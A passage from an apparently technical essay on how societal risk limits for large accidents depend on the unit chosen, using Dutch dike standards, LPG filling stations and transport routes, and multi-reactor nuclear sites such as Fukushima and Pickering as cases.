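The Dutch line covers only accidents with ten or more deaths, and for these the error is about 3% at most. To respect the ceiling exactly at ten deaths, C would have to be 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any risk analysis. For accidents that kill one person, C would have to be 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the shortcut would not be safe.

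The first step causes a larger error, because real plants can have accidents of many sizes. Suppose a plant has no accidents below ten deaths and its curve follows the line from ten deaths to 1,000. It complies with the limit, but its variance is about ten times that of a plant whose curve touches the line once. With 1,000 such plants, k·σ would be about 9.5, more than three times the ceiling. Høj's comparison of expected deaths showed the same weakness in limit lines generally. In practice, most plants are probably far below the line at most values of N, which lowers k·σ.

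### What the match with the industrial line proves

The history of the Dutch industrial limit suggests that it was not set as a thousandth of a national limit. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy* (Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, 2011) reports that the government first developed the line 10⁻³/N² for filling stations that sell LPG (liquefied petroleum gas), and later applied it to every site under the European rules on major accidents. *What is acceptable risk?* (Wessels and van Hengel, 1993) compares the separate approaches to acceptable risk of the housing and environment ministry and TAW. TU Delft says only that the industrial requirement "corresponds" to the formula for certain values.

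Other values would have produced the same limit. When k is 3, any pair with β²/N_A = 9 × 10⁻⁷ gives C = 10⁻³, including β = 0.03 with 1,000 installations, β = 0.01 with 111, and β = 0.1 with 11,111. TU Delft's own table lists β = 0.01 for factories, which with 1,000 installations would make C 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nine times stricter than the actual line. A formula with two adjustable inputs can reproduce almost any existing limit, so reproducing this one is weak evidence that the limit is right.

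The formula is more useful for finding the β that an installation limit implies. Someone who defends 10⁻³/N² for each installation, and believes that there are 1,000 of them, implicitly accepts a national line of 1/N² and a β of 0.03. If there are actually 4,000, the implied β is 0.06. A regulator can then ask whether that is a reasonable value for an involuntary risk. Vrijling and colleagues describe the degree of protection as a political choice, and β at least makes that choice explicit as a single number.

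The equal shares are also open to question. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 installations are small depots that could never kill ten people. They need no share of the national line, so the regulator could give the other 100 installations a C of 10⁻² each, ten times the present value, without exceeding the ceiling. The limit for a refinery therefore depends on whether the depots count as installations, although they do not affect the danger from the refinery.

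Equal shares also ignore cost. Jonkman and colleagues point out that the same line applies to installations of very different kinds and sizes, for which reducing risk further costs very different amounts. Treating people equally is a good reason for a uniform limit on individual risk, but a much weaker reason for giving every factory the same share of a national total. Requiring larger reductions where they cost least would reach the same total more cheaply.

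The formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and even a small correlation matters when there are many installations. If every pair of installations has a correlation of ρ, the national variance is N_A·C × [1 + (N_A − 1)ρ]. For 1,000 installations, a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. The assumption may be roughly right for chemical plants in different provinces, because their accidents have few causes in common, but it is badly wrong for floods.

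The number of installations also changes over time. If 1,000 installations hold permits at C = 10⁻³ and another 1,000 open on the same terms, k·σ rises from 3 to 4.2, which is 41% above the national ceiling. To bring the total back down to the ceiling, the regulator would have to halve C for every installation, including plants built to the old limit. The regulator could instead set C for the number of installations expected decades ahead, but the limit would be stricter than necessary in the meantime.

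### A limit for each dike ring

A dike ring is an area that flood defences and high ground protect from flooding. The Netherlands has about 100. TU Delft takes β = 0.1 for them, so the formula gives

C = (0.1 × 100 / (3 × √100))² = 0.11

TU Delft prints 0.1 × 1000 in this calculation. That would give C = 11, so the 1000 must be a slip for 100.

The line 0.11/N² is very strict for large rings. A flood that would kill 1,000 people in a ring may happen at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, or once in nine million years. TU Delft's individual limit for the same rings allows one flood in 10,000 years, assuming that a flood kills a tenth of the people exposed. The societal limit is the stricter of the two for floods that kill more than about 33 people.

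Jonkman and colleagues estimated how far the country was from such a line, using the yearly probability of a flood in each ring and the average number of deaths in one. They took the probabilities from a government project, assuming that every dike met the standards of the time. To estimate the deaths, they multiplied the ring's population by the fraction that a flood would reach, the fraction that would not have left in time, and a mortality of 0.5% to 1%, with the highest value on the coast. They assumed that the death toll follows an exponential distribution, which fitted the three rings that engineers had analysed in detail. They then found, for each ring, the lowest line C/N² that its curve stays under.

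| Dike ring | Flood probability per year | Average deaths in a flood | C | Multiple of 0.11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IJsselmonde | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,341 | 150 | about 1,350 |
| South Holland | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,566 | 103 | about 930 |
| Island of Dordrecht | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 393 | 39 | about 350 |
| West Brabant | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 452 | 39 | about 350 |

IJsselmonde would have to flood less than once in five million years to comply with the derived limit. The estimates are rough, and Jonkman and colleagues trust them more for comparing rings than for absolute values. But a factor of a thousand is too large to be due to rough inputs.

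The national ceiling leads to a similar result. The eight rings with the highest values of C together have only about 1.5 expected deaths a year. But if death tolls follow an exponential distribution, their combined σ is about 46, even if floods in different rings are independent. E(N) + 3σ(N) is then about 141, which is 14 times the ceiling for β = 0.1 and also above the ceiling of 100 for β = 1. Nearly all of this total comes from the σ term, so the dikes would have met a limit on expected deaths alone.

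### Floods that come together

Floods in neighbouring rings are not independent. In the 1953 flood, the sea broke through dikes in about 140 places, across about ten of the present ring areas. Jonkman and colleagues call this cumulation, a term from insurance. Suppose two identical rings each flood with probability P, and a flood in either one kills N people. If they never flood in the same event, floods with N deaths occur at a frequency of 2P. If they always flood together, floods with 2N deaths occur at a frequency of P. Expected deaths are the same, but the lowest limit line the pair can meet has C = 2PN² in the first case and 4PN² in the second.

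Jonkman and colleagues calculated their national curve for both extremes. In the first version, no two rings flood in the same event, so the frequencies add up. In the second, they divided the country into five water systems and assumed that all the rings in a system flood at once, so the deaths add up. This version reaches much higher death tolls. Above about 500 deaths, the area where both the rivers and the sea threaten the dikes accounts for most of the national risk.

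Cumulation would also change the limit for each ring. If 100 identical rings formed five groups of 20, and each group always flooded together, the national variance would be 5 × 20² × C = 2,000C instead of 100C. The allowed C would fall from 0.11 to 0.0056. This example exaggerates the effect. In river areas the dependence can even help, because a breach upstream lets water out of the river and lowers the load on dikes downstream. *Technisch-inhoudelijke uitwerking van eisen aan primaire keringen* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2016), the technical basis for new Dutch dike standards, calculated the national curve with and without this relief. The ministry expected the truth to lie between the two and set its requirements from the stricter calculation, without relief.

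The choice of unit was therefore open. Jonkman and colleagues list a city, a province, a dike ring, a water system and the country as candidates, with either administrative or natural boundaries. Policymakers favoured the dike ring because the legal standards already applied to rings and work on a ring's dikes mostly affects the people inside it. These are good reasons to give each ring its own requirement, but the water system is the better unit for adding up deaths because one storm can strike all of it.

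### What the government did with the ceiling

Jonkman and colleagues write that a societal limit can merely inform policy, serve as a reference value that authorities may exceed if they give reasons, or be a legal limit. The industrial line is a reference value. An authority has to justify letting a plant exceed it or allowing an increase in risk that stays below it.

The government came closer to using a national ceiling for floods than it ever did for industry, but it does not appear to have put one into law. *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016), the main report on the new dike standards, explains that the law sets a maximum flood probability for each segment of dike, in six classes from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Societal risk entered the calculation as a "performance requirement" for all the main defences together,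 which leaves open how each segment contributes. *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), a review of the standards by the Dutch water research institute Deltares, lists societal risk, individual risk and economic cost as the three criteria that engineers converted into requirements for each segment.

The ministry judged the national curve against TAW's line for β = 1. Since C rises with the square of β, that line is 100 times as high as the line for β = 0.1, the value that TU Delft lists for flooding. The β = 1 line permits floods with 1,000 or more deaths about once in 900 years, instead of once in 90,000. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter, reports that earlier work had proposed values from 0.1 to 1 for floods, so the ministry chose the most lenient value. Even so, the flood risk with the dikes as they would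 stand around 2015 to 2020 was far above the line.

Engineers working for the ministry explored several ways of dividing the national requirement. One rule set the same flood probability for segments with the same potential death toll, wherever they were. It was easy to explain, but it was not based directly on how much each segment added to the national risk. For the eastern part of the Nieuwe Waterweg, near Rotterdam, where a breach could kill about 2,800 people, the rule required a flood probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the cost-benefit analysis. It also allowed segments with few potential deaths to flood fairly often, so the expected deaths for the whole country were higher than under the method the government chose.

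That method started from the stricter of the individual and economic requirements for each segment. The resulting national curve fell just below the line for β = 1. The ministry then ranked the segments by their contribution to the variance in TAW's ceiling, calculated as probability times the square of the death toll. The line for β = 1 allows a total of 1,111, and the 15 ranked segments, treated as separate events, add up to about 1,010. Two of them, the eastern Nieuwe Waterweg and one in the Alblasserwaard, a polder east of Rotterdam, account for more than half of the 1,010. The government moved six "hot spots" into the next stricter class, which cuts the allowed probability to roughly a third.

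The national ceiling had a modest effect on the law. Individual risk and cost had already brought the total below a lenient ceiling, so societal risk changed the standards of only six segments. Slootjes and van der Most expect the new standards together to make floods with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times less likely, and floods with more than 1,000 deaths almost 50 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the permitted total would have been 11, about ninety times less than the total for the ranked segments, and societal risk would have determined the standards of many more dikes.

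The law also replaced the ring with a smaller unit, the segment, because a breach in one part of a ring can do far more damage than a breach in another. As a rule, the ministry started a new segment where the economic damage from a breach changed by more than a factor of five. It kept the segments similar in length because a longer segment has more places where it can fail, so it needs a stronger dike to meet the same failure probability. One segment runs for 40 kilometres along the Westerschelde estuary. Two kilometres at its western end protect the village of Hansweert, where a breach could kill more than 1,000 people. Breaches elsewhere on the segment would kill between 0 and 20. To limit the individual risk to its residents, Hansweert needs a standard of 1 in 100,000 a year. If that standard covered the whole segment and engineers divided it evenly by length, the two kilometres at Hansweert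 would get 1 in 2,000,000, twenty times stricter than necessary, and the other 38 would also need far stronger dikes than their own risk justifies. The ministry left Hansweert out when it set the segment's standard and proposed a separate local requirement for the village.

A national ceiling is easier to apply to dikes than to factories because the state is responsible for the whole system. The state can strengthen the dikes where doing so reduces the total risk most, and no competitor can add to that total by building a new dike ring. But nobody outside the government can force it to comply. Jonkman and colleagues note that a court challenge would fail if the government missed its own flood standards for budgetary reasons, whereas citizens can go to court when a local authority ignores the rules on industrial risk.

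The number of dike rings hardly changes, but the national risk can still grow with development behind the dikes. *Dutch Dikes and Risk Hikes*, an evaluation by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, found that the dikes had never been stronger, yet the risk of deaths and damage had become much greater since 1953 because the dike standards had not kept up with that development. The new standards could fall behind in the same way, since they limit how often a segment may flood and not how many people live behind it. If the number of potential deaths doubled everywhere, each segment's contribution to the national variance would quadruple, and the country could exceed the line for β = 1 while every dike met its legal standard.

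## Many small installations: LPG filling stations and transport routes

The Dutch line for industry, 10⁻³/N² a year for each installation, began as a rule for filling stations that sell LPG, a fuel some cars use. These stations are a hard test for a limit per installation because each one is a small business, there are about 2,000 of them, and an explosion at any one can kill dozens of people in the surrounding streets. Their number also changes as garages start or stop selling the fuel.

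The main danger comes from the tanker that supplies the station. KPMG's *Gedeelde risico's*, a 2004 study for five Dutch ministries, followed ammonia, chlorine and LPG from production to use. It describes how a petrol fire near an unloading tanker can heat the tank until it bursts after 20 to 30 minutes. The LPG boils off at once and ignites as a fireball that can kill people up to 300 metres away. Engineers call this a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion). A collision or faulty steel can also burst a cold tank, with effects reaching 250 metres. A torn unloading hose is a likelier accident, but its effects reach only about 45 metres. Hose failures therefore account for most of the individual risk next to a station, and tank explosions for the societal risk.

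### One total for 2,137 stations

KPMG counted 2,137 stations, of which 548 were above the limit line. It also added the stations' risks together, which the limit did not require. For the whole country over 100,000 years, it estimated 51 accidents with more than ten deaths each, or about one every 2,000 years, and 5,200 expected deaths.

If every station had been exactly on the limit line at ten deaths, there would have been 2,137 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.021 such accidents a year, or one every 47 years. The estimated total is about a fortieth of that, although a quarter of the stations broke the limit. This is possible because the line falls so steeply as the number of deaths rises. Even if the 548 stations that broke the limit accounted for the entire national risk, each would have had such an accident only about once in a million years. At that frequency, a station is over the line only if the accident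 kills more than about 32 people.

No Dutch regulator appears to have drawn the full national curve for LPG stations or set a limit for it, and KPMG's two totals are not enough to reconstruct the curve. The national line corresponding to the Dutch installation limit is 1/N², which allows 10⁻² accidents a year with ten or more deaths, 20 times the estimate. But if each of the 51 accidents killed 80 people, the stations' combined accident frequency would be more than three times what the line allows at 80 deaths. A toll of 80 is plausible, since KPMG's figures imply that the accidents a heat-resistant tanker coating would prevent kill up to about 80 people each.

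The totals were still useful for comparing remedies. The table combines KPMG's estimates with the cost per life saved reported in *Second opinion Ketenstudies ammoniak, chloor en LPG* (2004), a review by CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau.

| Measure | Stations over the line | Accidents with more than 10 deaths, per 100,000 years | Expected deaths per 100,000 years | Cost per life saved |
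| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 548 | 51 | 5,200 | |
| Heat-resistant coating on tankers | 49 | 9 | 1,800 | €0.6 million |
| Ending LPG sales at 596 stations, moving the filling point at 125 | 0 | 26 | 900 | €60 million |
| Better unloading hoses | 548 | 51 | 4,000 | €1.8 million |

Closing stations and moving filling points is the best remedy under the limit for each station, because it leaves no station over the limit. But it only halves the national chance of a large accident, because the stations that comply with the limit together still pose a substantial risk. The coating cuts that chance by more than 80%. Closures and moved filling points save more lives in total than the coating, partly because they also prevent the smaller hose accidents, but they cost a hundred times as much per life saved.

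The coating is cheap because only about 100 tankers supply all the stations. Coating one tanker cost an estimated €28,000 and made about 21 stations safer. An individual station owner has little reason to pay for that, and a limit per station gives the owner a reason only if that station exceeds it.

### From the study to an agreement

KPMG also looked at ending the use of LPG in cars by removing its tax advantage. This would have cut the stations' risk to zero. It would also have left society €0.6 to €1.4 billion better off in the main estimates, largely because LPG cars cost more to run than petrol or diesel cars. CPB agreed and thought the gain would be even larger. A limit for each station could not have prompted this proposal, because it only governs where stations may be, not whether LPG should be sold for cars.

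The cabinet rejected the idea because it wanted a solution with broad support. Instead, the environment ministry signed an agreement with the LPG trade in June 2005, reproduced in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2005). The trade promised to coat its tankers, fit better hoses and deal with the stations still over the limits by 2010, either by moving the filling point or the whole station or by ending LPG sales there. It had to pay for all of this, but it was not responsible for stations that exceeded the societal limit because a council had approved new building nearby after October 2004. The government was already dealing separately with about 200 urgent cases, where homes stood so close that the individual risk was above 10⁻⁵ a year.

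By 2012 there were about 1,800 stations, about 40% of them in or near built-up areas, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2012), a record of written answers to the lower house of parliament. Nearly all Dutch tankers had the coating. The government had planned to make protection against a BLEVE compulsory, but its lawyers found that international rules on the transport of dangerous goods did not let one country add its own construction requirements for tankers. Most treaty countries were not yet convinced that the coating was worth its cost. A foreign tanker without the coating could still supply a Dutch station, so the Netherlands could calculate a national total but could not fully control it.

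The government resorted to a second voluntary agreement with the fuel trade, set out in the Staatscourant (2016). In January 2022 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled that risk assessments for LPG stations have to assume tankers without the coating. Since then a station's calculated risk can exceed the limit even if only coated tankers visit it.

Politicians also disagreed over whether to use the safety gained to allow more building near stations. The ministry had offered to shorten the required distances around stations once the tankers had coatings, and KPMG counted the land this would free for building as a benefit. The Socialist Party objected that shorter distances would put more people within reach of an explosion. In the 2012 answers, the state secretary replied that larger distances are always safer, but that the policy was to limit the risk to an acceptable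 minimum. The Christian Democrats had asked how shorter distances could lower societal risk. The reply was that the coating lowers it as long as the surroundings stay the same, and that more building would raise it again. Under a limit per station, a safer tanker allows more people nearby until the risk reaches the limit again. A national ceiling set above the existing total risk would have allowed the same, so keeping the gain would have required lowering the ceiling after each improvement.

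### A limit for each kilometre

The tanker is subject to a different limit on its way to the station. For routes that carry dangerous goods, the Dutch limit is 10⁻²/N² a year for each kilometre, ten times as high as the limit for an installation. This allows a kilometre of road to have an accident with ten deaths once in 10,000 years, and one with 100 deaths once in a million. (KPMG gives the installation limit for ten deaths as once in a million years, but it also gives the transport limit as ten times higher, which would make the installation limit once in 100,000.) Uijt de Haag and Ale's manual for Dutch risk analysts, *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (2005), reports that the methods of calculating risk for transport and for fixed installations developed separately and differ, for example, on how often a tank fails catastrophically.

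The *Reference Manual Bevb Risk Assessment* (2023), from RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, explains how to apply the limit to natural gas pipelines. For every point along the pipe, the software calculates the societal risk curve for the kilometre centred on that point and finds how far the curve exceeds the limit. The analyst then reports the worst kilometre. The limit is not reduced for pipelines shorter than a kilometre.

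The length of the segment can decide whether a road meets the limit. Suppose a 20-kilometre road passes through a town for one kilometre. Accidents with ten or more deaths have a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year on that kilometre, spread evenly along it, and 10⁻⁶ a year on each of the other 19. For several segment lengths, the table compares the worst segment with a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year per kilometre and with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ a year per segment.

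| Segment length | Frequency on the worst segment, per year | Share of the limit that grows with length | Share of the fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 km | 0.75 × 10⁻⁴ | 300% | 75% |
| 1 km | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300% | 300% |
| 5 km | 3.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 61% | 304% |
| 20 km (whole road) | 3.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% | 319% |

If the limit grows with length, long segments make the road look safe, because the 19 quiet kilometres add allowance that the town uses up, whereas with a fixed limit short segments make it look safe. Britain gives a whole pipeline or railway line one fixed allowance, which puts it in the bottom right-hand corner and protects the town in this example.

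The Dutch procedure avoids averaging by testing the worst kilometre. It centres a kilometre on every point, so no one can choose where the segments begin. If the road through the town had a frequency of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and a segment boundary fell in the middle of the town, each half would count for 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ and pass, while a kilometre centred on the town would fail.

One kilometre is a sensible length of route for a risk limit on LPG transport. An exploding tanker can kill people up to 300 metres away, so someone living beside the road is exposed to explosions along about 600 metres of it. A kilometre is too short for toxic gases. KPMG says that ammonia from a large transport accident can be deadly several kilometres away. If that distance is three kilometres, someone living beside the route is exposed to accidents along six kilometres of it, each with its own allowance.

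Limits per kilometre also ignore the total risk of a route. Trains carried ammonia from Geleen in the south to IJmuiden on the coast without exceeding the societal limit anywhere. KPMG considered moving the ammonia to barges, under pressure and at ordinary temperature. The barges would not have exceeded the limit either, but across the ammonia transport that KPMG studied, accidents with more than ten deaths would have become seven times as frequent, rising from 0.65 to 4.59 per 100,000 years. If the barges had carried refrigerated ammonia, the frequency would have fallen slightly. KPMG adds that its method did not account for newer, stronger ships, so the sevenfold increase is probably too high. A regulator who looked only at the limits would have had no reason to prefer any of the three options.

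KPMG estimated that, in 100,000 years, LPG transport would cause about 31 accidents with more than ten deaths on the roads and about 8 on the railways. Adding the 51 at filling stations gives 90, or about one every 1,100 years, not counting depots, import terminals and refineries. Coating all 200 or so LPG road tankers, including those that do not supply filling stations, would prevent about 58 of the 90.

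The choice of unit affects how worthwhile the coating appears. CPB puts the cost per life saved at €9 million if only the benefit along the roads counts, far above the €1 to €2 million it cites as a common value for road-safety measures. If only the benefit at the stations counts, the cost is €0.6 million. An official responsible only for roads would probably have rejected the coating, even though it was good value for the country.

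### Rules in place of a total

The ministry ordered a national review to find cheaper ways to meet the safety goals. In a 2003 letter to parliament that KPMG quotes, the environment minister warned that meeting them by demolishing homes and cancelling building plans could cost many billions of euros, and called for solutions that covered whole chains of production, transport and use. The review did not require anyone to decide how many deaths a year the LPG trade as a whole could be allowed to cause.

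The Netherlands applies the same line to a filling station as to a refinery. Regulators could instead have kept a national total constant by giving each station a stricter line, as the formula for sharing a national ceiling among installations would require.

For everyday decisions, Dutch authorities use standard distances and tables instead of a full risk calculation for every station. The ministry sets the distances and municipalities have to apply them. RIVM's *GR tabel voor LPG tankstations die voldoen aan het LPG convenant* (2009) lists how many people may be near a standard station supplied by coated tankers before it exceeds the societal risk line. A station that sells 500 cubic metres of LPG a year may have between 330 and 450 people within 150 metres, depending on its layout and safety features. At 1,000 cubic metres, the lowest figure falls to 300. Planners can therefore check the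 limit by counting the people nearby. A separate guideline, Publicatiereeks Gevaarlijke Stoffen's *PGS 16* (2020), covers the safe storage and delivery of LPG.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* gives the Dutch reason for standardising: comparable results matter more than results that are correct in absolute terms. This is a good argument when a council has to treat two filling stations alike, but a weaker one for a national total, where the errors add up. The agency also points out that standard failure rates give a company no credit for extra safety measures, and so no incentive to take them.

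A standard distance that is too short can also leave hundreds of stations too close to homes, whereas an error in one station's own risk analysis affects only that station. Earlier RIVM research found that the calculated distances were larger than the legal ones for some LPG stations. The legal distances remain adequate where a station protects the tanker well against collisions and fire.

Germany uses fixed distances for hazardous plants without estimating frequencies. It bases them on reference accidents, which, according to the Danish agency, exclude larger events such as a tank collapse. Applied to an LPG station, the method would probably leave out the BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion), which accounts for most of the societal risk.

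Hydrogen filling stations may raise the same problem if they become common. Norway's directorate for civil protection consulted on new guidance for plants with flammable and pressurised substances in 2025 and published it in 2026. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026) includes leak and ignition models for hydrogen. The unit is a single facility, and the result is a map of individual risk around it. The municipality uses this map to restrict building. The guidance is mainly for Norway's 200 or so major-accident sites, but operators may use it for smaller facilities, which would usually include hydrogen filling stations.

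The Norwegian method uses individual risk, which does not depend on stations elsewhere, so it can be applied without knowing how many stations there will be. The Dutch state secretary defended LPG stations in towns on similar grounds in 2012, arguing that a station may stay if it keeps the required distances and the authority has justified its societal risk. But if the number of similar stations grew from ten to 2,000, large accidents would be about 200 times as frequent, and the Norwegian calculation would not include this increase.

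## Nuclear power: limits for a reactor, a site and a national programme

The Dutch limit applies to each filling station separately, and most nuclear regulators likewise set their goals per reactor-year. The goals are usually for core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to wreck the fuel. *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, puts national goals between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage and between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for a large release of radioactivity. Most countries treat these as targets, but Finland has a binding limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for large releases from new designs.

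The reactor is a natural unit for engineers. A goal per reactor lets a regulator compare one design with another, and it stays the same when a second reactor is added to the site. Probabilistic safety assessment, the engineers' main tool, has also traditionally modelled one reactor. It starts from events such as a burst pipe or a power cut, follows each through the possible failures of pumps, valves and operators, and adds up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 seemed to support this focus, since each destroyed a single reactor.

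Accident frequencies add up across reactors on one site as they do across chemical plants, so six reactors, each with a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, can have up to 6 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents per site-year. It is much harder to estimate how often several reactors fail in the same event.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three melted down within days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, including that of Unit 4, which had no fuel in its core. The hydrogen in that building had come from Unit 3 through connected ventilation pipes. Units 5 and 6 survived because one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working and the operators ran cables from it to Unit 5.

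The Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other during an accident, and that simultaneous accidents require the same equipment and emergency crews. Radiation from one damaged reactor can also keep workers away from another that they could still save.

An assessment that treated the reactors as independent would have missed all this. If each had a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, it would have predicted three meltdowns in the same year only once in 10¹² years.

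Fukushima also shows that the accident rate depends on whether reactors or accidents are counted. Commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five reactors had melted down in three accidents. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800. The first rate suits an engineer estimating how often a reactor is lost, but a government would use the second to estimate how often it will face a nuclear emergency.

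### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two reactors on one site each have a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. But if a tenth of each reactor's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a flood or the loss of a shared cooling-water intake, both fail together 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ times a year, or once in a million years instead of once in ten billion.

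| Outcome, per year | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one reactor fails | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At least one fails | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shared cause makes the double accident 10,000 times as frequent, although each reactor's own accident frequency is still 10⁻⁵. A regulator who sees only those two separate frequencies cannot tell the two columns apart. The frequency of at least one accident falls slightly, because some accidents that would have happened separately now coincide.

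Adding the two reactors' F-N curves also misses the larger death toll of a double accident. If an accident at one reactor kills 100 people and a double accident kills 200, the sum is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year up to 100 deaths and zero above that. The site's real curve is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year up to 100 deaths and 10⁻⁶ a year from there to 200.

Expected deaths are 0.002 a year either way. If the double accident kills 300 because evacuation and rescue break down, expected deaths rise by only 5%, to 0.0021. Someone who judges risk by expected deaths, as Evans and Verlander recommend, can therefore nearly ignore shared causes in this example, but they matter far more to someone who particularly wants to prevent the largest accidents.

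The double-accident frequency is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it is proportional to the shared fraction, and double meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure that fraction directly. A fraction of 1% gives a frequency of 10⁻⁷, and 30% gives 3 × 10⁻⁶. Analysts have to estimate the fraction from the possible links between reactors. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists many, including shared pumping stations and power lines, identical parts with identical maintenance, a reserve generator that can serve only one reactor at a time, and buildings that the same earthquake would damage. Some links help, since an undamaged reactor can supply a neighbour with power, as Unit 6 did at Fukushima.

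### Adding up a site

A site also has pools and dry stores of used fuel, which can release radioactivity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) uses the example of a site with two reactors and one fuel pool. An accident could involve any one of these sources, any two, or all three, which gives seven possible outcomes. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so an analyst can add their frequencies to get the site total. A site with n sources has 2ⁿ − 1 outcomes, so one with eight sources has 255. The IAEA expects analysts of large sites to use cautious approximations instead of examining every combination.

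In the IAEA's scheme, the analyst adds up the risk for each reactor over its operating states (such as full power and shutdown), then over hazards (such as equipment failure, fire and earthquake), and finally over all the sources on the site. Frequencies of separate accident sequences add, and so do their average estimates, however uncertain each one is. But some quantities don't add:

- A reactor can't be at full power and shut down at once. Suppose core damage has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year at full power and 4 × 10⁻⁵ during shutdown, both as rates for a whole year in that state. A reactor that is shut down for a tenth of the time has a total of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and not 5 × 10⁻⁵.
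- Damage to a reactor core and damage to fuel in a pool are different events with different consequences. The IAEA prefers to add them as releases of radioactivity or as harm to people.
- The chance of core damage given a particular fault is a conditional probability. A sum of these over different faults generally has no clear meaning as a measure of total risk.

A subtler problem is that the estimates vary in quality. Engineers have studied equipment failures for decades and can estimate them realistically, but they often make cautious assumptions about fires or tornadoes because a detailed study would cost too much. Suppose the realistic estimate for equipment failures is 10⁻⁵ a year and the cautious one for fire is 6 × 10⁻⁵, when the true fire figure is 10⁻⁵. The estimated total is 7 × 10⁻⁵, three and a half times the true total. Halving the risk from equipment failures would seem to remove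 7% of the total when it really removes 25%, so the operator might spend the money on fire doors instead.

The IAEA therefore wants analysts to report the parts alongside the total and to note how realistic and how uncertain each part is. In a trial at two plants, engineers found that an overly cautious estimate for one external hazard could have led to an overly restrictive decision. Under Canadian guidance, as the IAEA describes it, regulators should look for such bias before drawing conclusions from a total that exceeds a goal.

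This advice is sensible, but the sum is still useful. If every part is cautious and the total still meets the goal, the site passes, while a total above the goal is inconclusive. The sum is dangerous only when it leaves out a shared cause, because caution about single reactors can't make up for understating the joint frequency by a factor of 10,000.

Analysts disagree about how to model accidents at a site with several reactors. Some model the whole site at once, which makes them less likely to miss a joint accident but produces an enormous number of combinations. Others extend each reactor's existing model to include its neighbours' effects, then combine only the important sequences. This takes less work, but it may miss a joint accident that looks minor in each reactor's own model. The Nuclear Energy Agency found no consensus on the choice, and most countries had no plans to add a goal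 for a whole site.

### Pickering's whole-site assessment

In 2013 Canada's nuclear regulator asked Ontario Power Generation for a whole-site assessment of its Pickering plant near Toronto, or at least a method for one. The company finished it in December 2017. According to the IAEA, analysts sorted each reactor's accident sequences by whether they involved one, two or four reactors. A fault in one reactor's power control counts as a single-reactor accident. An earthquake that disables only equipment shared by several reactors counts as one accident for all of them.

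The sorting prevents double counting. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four reactors has a large-release frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, of which 2 × 10⁻⁶ comes from accidents that affect all four. Adding the four frequencies gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which counts each shared accident four times. The site has 4 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, and one in seven of them involves all four reactors. Adding the frequencies therefore overstates how often accidents happen and does not show how large the worst ones are.

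The company then added up the results for the different hazards and for the plant's older and newer halves. It had no full release analysis for internal floods, earthquakes and high winds, so it estimated those releases cautiously from the core-damage figures. It assessed the used-fuel pools and dry store separately and judged their risk to be low.

Canada had no site-wide goal to compare the total with. The company used the goal for a single reactor, which allows a release of more than 10¹⁴ becquerels of caesium-137 at most 10⁻⁵ times a year. Fukushima released roughly a hundred times that amount. Pickering had six operating reactors in 2017, so a single allowance of 10⁻⁵ for the whole site would be six times as strict as one for each reactor.

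According to the Canadian account, whole-site assessments may add little, because Pickering's reactors share so many systems that each reactor's assessment already includes its neighbours. That is a good argument for an engineer deciding which pump to improve, but the people of Toronto are exposed to all the reactors and can't work out their total risk from six overlapping figures.

### American and British units

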